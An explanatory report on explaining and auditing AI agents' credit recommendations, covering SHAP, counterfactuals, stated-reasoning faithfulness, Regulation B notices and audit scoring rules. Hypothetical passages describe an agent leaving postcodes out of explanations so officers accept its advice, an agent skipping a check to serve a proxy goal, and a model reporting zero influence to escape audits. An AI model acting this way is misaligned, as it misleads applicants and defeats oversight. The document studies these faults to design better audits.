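# Explainability audits and human review of AI agents' recommendations in regulated sectors

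## Recommendations, explanations, audits and human review

An agent recommendation is a decision or action that an AI system proposes, often after several steps of gathering data and using software tools. In lending, medicine, drug manufacturing and finance, a person may have to approve the proposal, and someone may have to justify it months later to a customer or an inspector. In human review, also called keeping a human in the loop, a person examines a recommendation and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. In an explainability audit, someone other than the system's operator, or a separate function inside the operator's firm, tests whether the explanations that come with recommendations are accurate and meet the rules that apply. Both practices depend on whether explanations report what actually produced the recommendations, and human review also depends on whether the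 reviewer catches bad recommendations.

In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a bank for a loan. An AI agent fetches the applicant's credit file, finds heavy debt and several late payments, and passes both facts to a scoring tool, a separate statistical model that estimates the chance of default. The tool returns 40%. The bank's limit is 20%, so the agent advises the loan officer to refuse. If the officer asks why, the bank could offer any of four different things as the explanation.

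### Four explanations of one refusal

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gets that number by averaging an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. With two inputs the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the scoring tool predicts default at 4% for applicants with neither problem, 8% for heavy debt alone, 4% for late payments alone, and 40% for both together. Suppose also that half of all applicants have heavy debt, half have late payments, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction then depends on how much of the applicant's file is known:

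| Known about the applicant | Average predicted default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Heavy debt | 24% |
| Late payments | 22% |
| Both | 40% |

Reveal the debt first and the prediction rises by 10 points, then by another 16 when the late payments come in. Reveal the late payments first and it rises by 8, then by 18 for the debt. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives debt (10 + 18) / 2 = 14 points and late payments (16 + 8) / 2 = 12. Added to the starting average of 14, they make exactly 40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they show that only one set of additive attributions satisfies it along with two further conditions. (A missing input gets zero, and an input whose effect in the model grows never gets a smaller number.)

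The numbers are well defined but easy to misread. If this applicant had a clean payment record, the tool would return 8%. An officer who sees "late payments: +12" may instead subtract 12 from 40 and expect 28%, which is still over the limit. The subtraction is wrong because late payments matter only in combination with heavy debt, and SHAP splits the joint effect between the two. The numbers also depend on who else applies. If nine in ten applicants with heavy debt also pay late, and nine in ten who pay late also have heavy debt, the same tool and applicant yield 10 and 9.6 instead of 14 and 12. The common shortcut of treating the inputs as unrelated would then give 10.8 and 8.8.

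A larger omission is that the attribution covers only the tool's 40%, and the tool is one step in what the agent did. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalent question for an agent is why it took this action at this point, given the other actions open to it. Attributions for single steps help answer that question only when they come with a list of those alternatives and of the information the agent had.

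A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the answer to change. The standard form comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on outside facts, but not the model's internal logic. The paper presents this as an advantage, since nobody has to examine the inside of the model to produce the explanation. Anyone who can run the system can also check the explanation with a counterfactual test, by changing one input and seeing whether the output changes.

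Several counterfactuals can hold at once. Our applicant would have passed with lower debt (4%) or with no late payments (8%), and the bank chooses which to mention. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, worry mainly about this choice, because any explanation that highlights a few features withholds the rest. They also point out that changing a feature requires an action, which may affect other features. Someone told to raise their income may change jobs, which resets their length of employment and may lead the lender to refuse the loan for that reason. A lender who looks for the smallest change that would bring approval can also end up with different reasons from one who lists where the applicant falls furthest below average. This difference matters where the law requires lenders to state reasons.

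Stated reasoning is the reasons a language model writes in words, before or after its answer (researchers call it chain of thought or self-explanation). Here the agent might write that debt is high, recent payments were late, and the estimated risk exceeds the bank's limit. This is the only one of the four that runs from the credit file to the advice in language an officer can read in ten seconds. But it is the model's own report, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it can diverge from what drives the behaviour, especially when tool results dominate later steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions that would make it a faithful explanation:

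- Each step is causally relevant. If someone rewrites "payments were late" as "payments were on time" and the advice stays the same, the step was idle.
- The conclusion causally depends on the reasoning, and not on, say, a stray note in the file that reads "refuse".
- The reasoning is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause, though it need not narrate every internal computation.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the domain.

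They loosen the last condition themselves, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning truthfully.

The fourth candidate is a log of steps and tool calls, also called an execution trace. It should record that the agent opened the credit file, what it sent to the scoring tool and what came back. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that note a database call but omit the query and the returned data, so an auditor knows the call happened but can't reconstruct it. Even a full log shows what each step did, but the reader has to infer what the step relied on. If the agent opened the credit file and a news story about the applicant's employer, the log lists both but doesn't show which one influenced the advice.

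Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, extract more information from logs by separating what the agent wrote from what the tools returned. If the agent treats the applicant's income as verified but only its own notes support that, their method marks the point as resting on internal evidence alone. They don't try to judge whether the final answer is correct.

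*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history can be complete enough for debugging and still omit who authorised an action and under which policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information as well. That would help, but entries that are the model's own account of itself have the same weakness as its other stated reasoning.

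### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be measured separately because people can judge plausibility but not faithfulness. A reader who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

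An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is not faithful to how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. Such explanations would be adequate for some purposes, but not for a bank that has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, because the highlighted words would have had nothing to do with the refusal.

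Language models probably make the problem worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings of answers may hinder faithful self-explanation, and notes that most evaluations of such explanations assess plausibility. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. They use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validation as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An audit finding that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the auditor names the test used and the range of cases it covered.

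### Four faults an audit might look for

Suppose an auditor pulls the refused application from the files. The recommendation may be wrong even though the explanation is faithful. For example, the credit bureau may have merged the records of two people with the same name, so that the debt belongs to somebody else. The explanation correctly reports that the agent used this debt. An officer needs only the explanation and the applicant's bank statements to catch the error, because the explanation states the false fact.

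The explanation may also be unfaithful without any intent. Suppose the bank lets the agent propose exceptions to the 20% limit, and the postcode in the file sways the agent against proposing one. The stated reasoning mentions only debt and late payments, because refusals usually read that way in the text the model learned from. A careful reader can sometimes spot unfaithful reasoning from the text alone, as when, in an example Barez and colleagues describe, the reasoning gets a figure wrong and later uses the right one without mentioning the correction. The postcode's influence isn't visible in the text, but a counterfactual test would expose it if the auditor thought to vary the postcode. If the model had reached its answer by an internal shortcut and presented it in coherent prose, Barez and colleagues think only inspection of the model's internals would show it.

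An explanation is deceptive if it gives the reader a false belief about the recommendation or its grounds, and the system produces it because it has that effect. For example, if training rewarded an agent whenever officers accepted its advice, and officers queried refusals that mentioned postcodes, the agent might learn to leave postcodes out. Its explanation could be identical to one that was unfaithful but not deceptive. A counterfactual test can show that the explanation is unfaithful, but to call it deceptive the auditor also needs evidence of why the system produced it, such as the postcode reappearing in the agent's reasoning when the agent has grounds to think no officer will read that reasoning. In practice the line between the two faults is blurry, because ordinary training already pushes systems some way towards deception if human raters reward convincing explanations.

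Misaligned behaviour serves an aim other than the one the system was meant to serve, and an explanation of it can be true but incomplete. Suppose a second register would have shown that the applicant paid off the debt last month, and the tool would then have returned 4% instead of 40%. The bank wants accurate decisions, but the agent has learned to keep defaults low among the loans it recommends. Refusal is safe by that measure, so the agent never consults the second register. Every sentence in its explanation is true. Under Barez and colleagues' completeness condition, the explanation accounts for the 40% but not for the recommendation, so an auditor has to decide what it is supposed to explain before judging whether it is complete. The log would help only someone who knew that a second lookup was available and checked whether the agent had made it.

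A reader who has only the explanation and some knowledge of the applicant can therefore catch the merged credit file and sometimes an unfaithful explanation that contradicts itself. The deceptive explanation and the skipped register would normally go unnoticed. Even the detectable errors will be missed if the officer doesn't check, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes that more likely.

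### Auditing a system and reviewing a case

Four parties might audit the bank's agent: the developer that built the model, the bank that deploys it, an outside auditor, and a regulator. How much they can find depends heavily on their access. A black-box auditor sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box auditor can also inspect the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access, which is partial, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes internal teams as typically having white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators something between the two, and outside researchers only black-box. A bank that rents its model doesn't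 fit neatly into these categories, because it may see less of the model than the developer does but holds the credit files, the logs and the officers' decisions.

According to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits and don't regard them as independent. External auditors would be more credible, but they usually have less access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a rule from professional auditing that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance.

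Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor needs and argues that its results necessarily match how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are too many possible inputs to test, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Both points seem right. A black-box result is solid evidence of how the system handles the auditor's queries under the test conditions. Such evidence can reveal the postcode effect, but probably not a shortcut nobody suspected.

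An audit also looks for patterns across many cases, whereas a human reviewer judges each case separately. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 applications a month and the postcode changes its advice in 30 of them. Officers who review every case see 30 ordinary refusals, but an auditor who reruns all 1,000 with a different postcode sees the advice change in those 30. The auditor should also rerun the applications unchanged, since a language model's answers can vary from run to run. However, an audit that finds no problems in January cannot help an applicant whose file the bureau merges with a stranger's in March. Only a person who looks at that case before the refusal takes effect can stop it.

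Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that build the most capable models. The paper recommends combining periodic deep assessments with reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident, and with continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

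Human review can itself be audited. Vadlamani and colleagues list audits of how people understand, trust and act on a system's output, but acknowledge that good benchmarks for them don't exist. A bank's statement that "a loan officer reviews every refusal" is at least partly checkable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone making such a claim to fix in advance the policy, the cases and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. A single refusal shown to have gone out without approval then contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every refusal, preferably from a system the agent doesn't write to, because a log can't show an event that nobody recorded. If a needed record is missing, the claim remains undecidable. Even with complete records, an auditor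 could establish when an officer approved our applicant's refusal, but not what the officer understood about it.

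## Credit denials in the United States: the reasons a lender must state

A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. It must also send one for certain unfavourable changes to existing credit and for some refusals to increase it. This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it.

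Regulation B comes with an official interpretation, a series of numbered comments on what its provisions mean. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, pick out the comments that matter most for scoring models:

- The stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
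- A lender that uses a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons. The interpretation offers two examples: name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or those furthest below the average of all applicants.

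Another comment advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, as Arunkumar V notes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026).

Requiring lenders to report accurately the factors "actually considered or scored" comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A notice that lists debt and late payments because refusals usually do is inadequate if the model's score depended on something else. Accurate reasons serve the law's purposes. According to the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain themselves. A lender free to state any harmless reason would not face that pressure. Notices also let applicants see where they fell short and correct errors, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else.

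### What the bureau withdrew and what it changed

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, has withdrawn two circulars relevant to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the bureau's sample notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to May 12, 2025. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the 2023 circular in the same batch. The bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a notice from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

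The withdrawal left the duty unchanged because it did not alter the statute, the regulation or the official interpretation on which the duty rests. Applicants did, however, lose a convenient official statement. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary of the position, a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Anyone making that argument now has to base it on the comment on factors "actually considered or scored", which makes no exception for models their owners can't interpret.

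According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could break the law if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. It took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A separate 2026 rule on small-business lending data has little to do with explanations.

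Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the April rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently. Suppose a model counts an applicant's postcode against them, and most people who live there belong to one ethnic group. If nobody intended the resulting disparity, it no longer breaches Regulation B on its own. But if the postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, a notice that omits it is still inaccurate.

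### From a score to a list of reasons

Since the regulation prescribes no method, lenders have to devise one. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure, for which the company later filed a patent application, and Shanklin and colleagues take it apart in detail. It runs as follows:

1. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. For the later steps the procedure converts the probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).
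2. The lender groups related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
3. It picks a reference, the profile of an applicant it would approve.
4. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using a variant of SHAP called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. Starting from the reference profile, it switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and, as in SHAP, averages each factor's effect over every possible order.
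5. It names the factors with the largest shares.

An invented model shows how much hangs on the third step. Its denial score is 0.9 if the applicant has a short job history and also a late payment or high card use. The score is 0.5 for a late payment or high card use without the short history, and 0.1 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone above 0.6. Our applicant has all three problems and scores 0.9. (The sums below use the plain score to keep them short, and log-odds give the same ranking.)

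The reference applicant has none of the three problems and scores 0.1. The problems can be added in six orders. The late payment adds 0.4 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.8 in the one where it follows only the short job history. In the other three, high card use has already been added and the late payment adds nothing. The average is 1.6/6, or about 0.27. High card use has the same average by symmetry. Short job history adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first and 0.4 in the other four, which also averages 0.27, so all three factors tie. If the notice has room for only two reasons, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which two the applicant sees.

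If the reference is instead someone who only just passed, with a score of 0.5, the gap to explain is 0.4. Such a person has a longer job history than the applicant, but also has a late payment, high card use or both. Whichever of these people the lender picks, the applicant's short job history accounts for the whole gap. The notice now has one principal reason instead of three, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

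### Three measures of faithfulness that disagree

An auditor can score the notice with one of several formulas. Shanklin and colleagues compare three that researchers proposed in 2019 and 2020. In these formulas, s(x) is the model's score on the applicant's file, R stands for the reasons named, and φ is a feature attribution.

- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). It measures how much of the score disappears if the named reasons are all that remains. Lower is better.
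- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with R removed). It measures how far the score falls without the named reasons. Higher is better.
- **Infidelity** = the average, over a chosen set of changes I to the file, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². It measures how badly the attribution predicts what each change does to the score. Lower is better.

Nobody can delete a job history from a credit file, so here "removing" a factor means setting it to the value of the applicant without problems. For the invented model the results are:

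| Reasons named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short job history | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Late payment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short job history, late payment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Late payment, high card use | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the notice gives one reason, "late payment" ranks first by sufficiency and "short job history" ranks first by comprehensiveness. If it gives two, the top-ranked pairs also differ, and the top pair by comprehensiveness no longer includes short job history. Both rankings are accurate for this model. A late payment alone is enough to raise the score to 0.5, but removing it from this file doesn't change the score, because high card use has the same effect.

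Infidelity depends on which changes the auditor tries. If each change resets one factor, the score falls by 0.4 for job history and does not change for the other two. An attribution of 0.4, 0 and 0 then has an infidelity of zero, while the B-Shap attribution, which gives each factor 0.27, has an infidelity of about 0.05. If the only change resets all three factors at once, the score falls by 0.8. The B-Shap values add up to that fall, so their infidelity is zero, and the other attribution has an infidelity of 0.16.

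Shanklin and colleagues prove that no pair of the three formulas always agrees. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs and scores from 0 to 20, in which adding an input never lowers the score. They compare three attributions of one output, taking the two top-ranked inputs of each as the named reasons:

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
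|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each formula picks a different winner. A vendor with three candidate methods could truthfully advertise any of them as the most faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues think better measurement would not end such disputes. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form, which states what changes to try, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. All eight test the explanation against the model's behaviour, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims, and a list of reasons doesn't by itself show which interpretation is right. "Late payment" could mean that the late payment would have been enough for a denial or that the applicant would have done better without it. On this view, an auditor has to decide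 what the notice claims before choosing a measure, and the setting may help the auditor decide. The argument covers only measures that compare a model's outputs. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about a model's internal computation would have a more basic disagreement with all eight.

### What the law settles and what it leaves to the lender

Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure implies a test of faithfulness, though it contains no explicit one. The test involves resetting a group of factors to the reference values and recording two numbers: how far the score falls, and what share of the notice's stated reasons was in the group. This is repeated for every group that includes at least one factor and leaves at least one out. The result is the weighted correlation between the two numbers, with the most weight on groups that contain very few factors or nearly all of them.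 Among notices of a given length, those with the highest correlation are exactly the ones the bank's procedure would select. The question is whether the law supports this definition of a faithful notice.

Shanklin and colleagues find some support for comparing the applicant with a profile close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of approving it, and one of the official examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The support is limited because the second official example uses the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference profile close to the pass mark, though its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

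How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant for whom a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, while neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. B-Shap assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the card figure was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

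Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve the problem in this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. The official interpretation does not specify which approach to use, so a lender can pick whichever defensible method yields the least awkward reasons.

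The analysis also assumes that the model and its cut-off alone determine the decision. If a loan officer reviews the agent's advice, the officer may deny the loan because of something in a bank statement. That would be a factor "actually considered", but no attribution computed on the scoring model would include it.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A lender might use a language model to turn B-Shap's numbers into the words a notice needs. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role. They trained two models to predict default, using 39,239 loans from the US platform LendingClub with 24 features per loan. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They ranked each applicant's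 features by coefficient times value for the regression and by SHAP for XGBoost.

When the language models were given the ranking and asked only to reproduce it, they made one error in 3,000 lists, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a feature's name. The task asked only for lists, so the result doesn't show that the models would reproduce the ranking accurately in a denial letter.

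Geng and colleagues then withheld the ranking. The language models saw an applicant's data, the predicted probability and the loan's actual outcome, and had to name the four most important features. Some prompts also included two worked examples with their correct rankings. The table gives the average share of the four features that matched the reference, over about 500 loans per cell:

| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
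|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 16.7% on average. Three of the six results without examples are below that, which suggests that the language models consistently favored features other than the ones the scoring models used. Even the best result is only about two correct reasons out of four. These are older language models, and newer ones might do better, but their answers would still be guesses because they don't have access to the scoring model.

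Even when a language model makes the credit prediction itself, its explanation can conflict with its SHAP values. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) estimate whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. They computed SHAP values on 250 loans and compared them with the models' explanations of two features. The explanations agreed with SHAP on LendingClub's sub-grade, a rating of credit quality. All three models' explanations also described a higher debt-to-income ratio as making repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the likelihood of repayment.

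*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using four small open models and three datasets: bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayments, and expiring licences of finance workers in Hong Kong. The models stated whether each numerical feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and the researchers compared these answers with SHAP results. To find each feature's direction under SHAP, they correlated its values with its SHAP values and counted correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Random guessing would agree with SHAP a third of the time. When the models also had to give a short rationale, agreement averaged 57.2% for Gemma-2-9B, 47.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 37.2% for Mistral-7B and 29.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On the loan data, the models agreed with SHAP on eight, seven, seven and three of 12 features, in the same order.

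The researchers suspect that the models respond to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. But they asked about features in general, in separate prompts from the predictions. A model that fails this test cannot describe its own tendencies, but it might still give a true reason for a particular refusal.

### Is SHAP a fair yardstick?

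These mismatches are evidence against the language models only if SHAP is right about what drove the scores. The invented credit model gives one ground for doubt, because the same refusal produced either a three-way tie or a single reason, depending on the reference.

The estimates in both AlMarri studies were also rough. Each SHAP calculation on a language model requires many runs, about 440 per loan in the version they used. To limit the number of runs, the studies sampled only four of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ orders in which 21 features can be switched, and summarised the comparison population in five average profiles. Much of the random error should cancel out over 250 loans, so the direction of a strong effect is probably correct, but a single applicant's ranking would be much less reliable. In addition, a feature whose effect first rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero,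 and so fall in the neutral band, even if the model depends on it heavily.

SHAP can be hard to interpret even for conventional models. In the LendingClub study, the researchers also trained LightGBM, another model built from decision trees, and its SHAP values showed higher interest rates raising the predicted chance of repayment. This is probably because the interest rate and the sub-grade carry much the same information, and the model uses one to correct the other. Telling a borrower that a high interest rate counted in their favour would accurately describe the model's arithmetic but teach them nothing useful about credit.

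The logistic regression in Geng and colleagues' experiment offers a partial check because it needs no SHAP estimate. Multiplying each feature's coefficient by its value gives contributions that, together with the constant, add up exactly to the model's log-odds. Without examples, all three language models agreed with these contributions even less than with SHAP. But this method measures every input from zero, so an ordinary income can rank as a large contribution simply because it is far from zero. This may explain some of the results below chance.

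The objection weakens the percentages, but it doesn't make the language models' accounts more credible, because they have no better evidence behind them. A counterfactual test is more direct for a disputed case. An auditor can raise the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in Gemma's prompt, keep everything else the same, and run it again several times. If the estimated chance of repayment goes up, Gemma's statement is false for that applicant, whatever SHAP shows.

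### Reasons an applicant can act on

A true reason may still be useless to the person who receives it. Suppose the lender with the invented model lowers its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4. If the applicant builds up a longer job history, the score falls to 0.5 and the lender refuses again. Clearing the late payment alone leaves the score at 0.9. The applicant can reach 0.1 and get the loan only by dealing with both the late payment and the card use. Acting on the single reason ranked highest by either sufficiency or comprehensiveness would therefore lead to another refusal.

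Arunkumar V measured how often language models give advice of this kind. The study used seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. None concerns credit. Every decision follows fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse it, and the results don't depend on SHAP. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, either of which barred admission. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. If the family brought them under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

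The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, but not what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. When a request fails on several independent grounds, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough for a recourse-valid explanation in 95% to 100% of the refusals with two or more grounds.

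Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. For refusals with several reasons, open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse-valid explanations in 23% to 70% of cases, while five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 92% to 99%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent grounds. Whether an explanation cited a true reason did not predict whether it would help, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

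This matters for audits that use language models as judges. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judge models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (0.56 to 0.62 on the same scale). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An auditor would need to test a judge on some cases with known answers to find out whether it can tell useful explanations from useless ones.

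Requiring three small models to tell the applicant exactly what to change did not help. Following their advice reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The three small models did best, averaging 95%, when the prompt listed every reason, computed from the rules. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that language models are much better at passing on reasons than at working them out.

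The figures come from artificial cases in which every combination of facts was equally likely. Another language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation, and on a sample of 200, its verdicts on recourse matched those of a human labeller 95% of the time. The results should carry over best to lenders with several hard limits, any one of which leads to refusal, and less well to lenders that use a points-based model, where a large improvement in one factor can make up for weakness in another.

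Regulation B requires a lender to state its reasons for denying credit, but not to tell the applicant how to get approved. If five independent limits each rule out a loan, a lender that follows the advice to give no more than four reasons will state four true ones and omit the fifth. An applicant who fixes those four problems and reapplies will be refused again because of the fifth.

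## Which stated reasons an auditor should check

An auditor can use a counterfactual test to check whether late payments really counted against an applicant, but should try several replacement values because a single one can mislead. A lender with 24 features per file and 1,000 files a month would need 72,000 runs a month to test every feature three times, so most auditors will have to choose which reasons to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious choice, checking the reasons to which the model gave most weight, can reward a model for hiding what influenced it.

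### Scoring a report of influence

In this setup, the auditor divides an input into factors. The model answers a question about the input, then rates each factor's influence on the answer from 0 to 1. For a hiring question, for example, the factors include the candidate's identity and the job's requirements. Identity has an influence of 0 if replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" never changes the answer, and the requirements have an influence of 1 if removing the requirement of punctuality always changes it.

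The influence Δ of a factor is the probability that the answer changes when the auditor replaces that factor with a randomly chosen alternative and leaves the rest alone. The auditor can estimate Δ by making n such replacements and recording the share D that change the answer. This estimate is right on average, with a variance of Δ(1 − Δ)/n, which is largest when replacing the factor changes the answer half the time and zero when it always or never does.

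The Counterfactual Brier Score compares the reported number p with the estimate. Each factor the auditor checks costs the model (p − D)², and the score is minus the sum of these costs, so 0 is perfect. On average, a checked factor costs

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The left-hand term is zero if the model reports the true influence. The other term is the noise, which adds to the penalty for any checked factor, whatever the model reports. Reporting the true influence therefore gives the best expected score if the report can't affect which factors the auditor checks. But an unchecked factor carries no penalty, so a model that can affect which factors are checked can avoid the noise penalty.

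### Two factors and one audit

Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor can afford to check one of them, using three trials. The noise on a checked factor is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. Under a report-following rule, the chance of a check is proportional to the number the model reports, and a report of all zeros triggers no check. Under a fixed rule, the auditor checks each factor with probability 0.5 whatever the report says. The expected scores are:

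| Audit rule | Truth (0.5 and 0.5) | Silence (0 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks follow the report | −0.083 | 0 |
| Fixed chance of 0.5 for each factor | −0.083 | −0.333 |

Under either rule, the auditor has a 50% chance of checking each factor for a truthful model, and the model's penalty is 0.083 whichever factor the auditor picks. A silent model has no penalty if checks follow the report. Under the fixed rule, its penalty is its squared error plus the noise, or 0.5² + 0.083 = 0.333.

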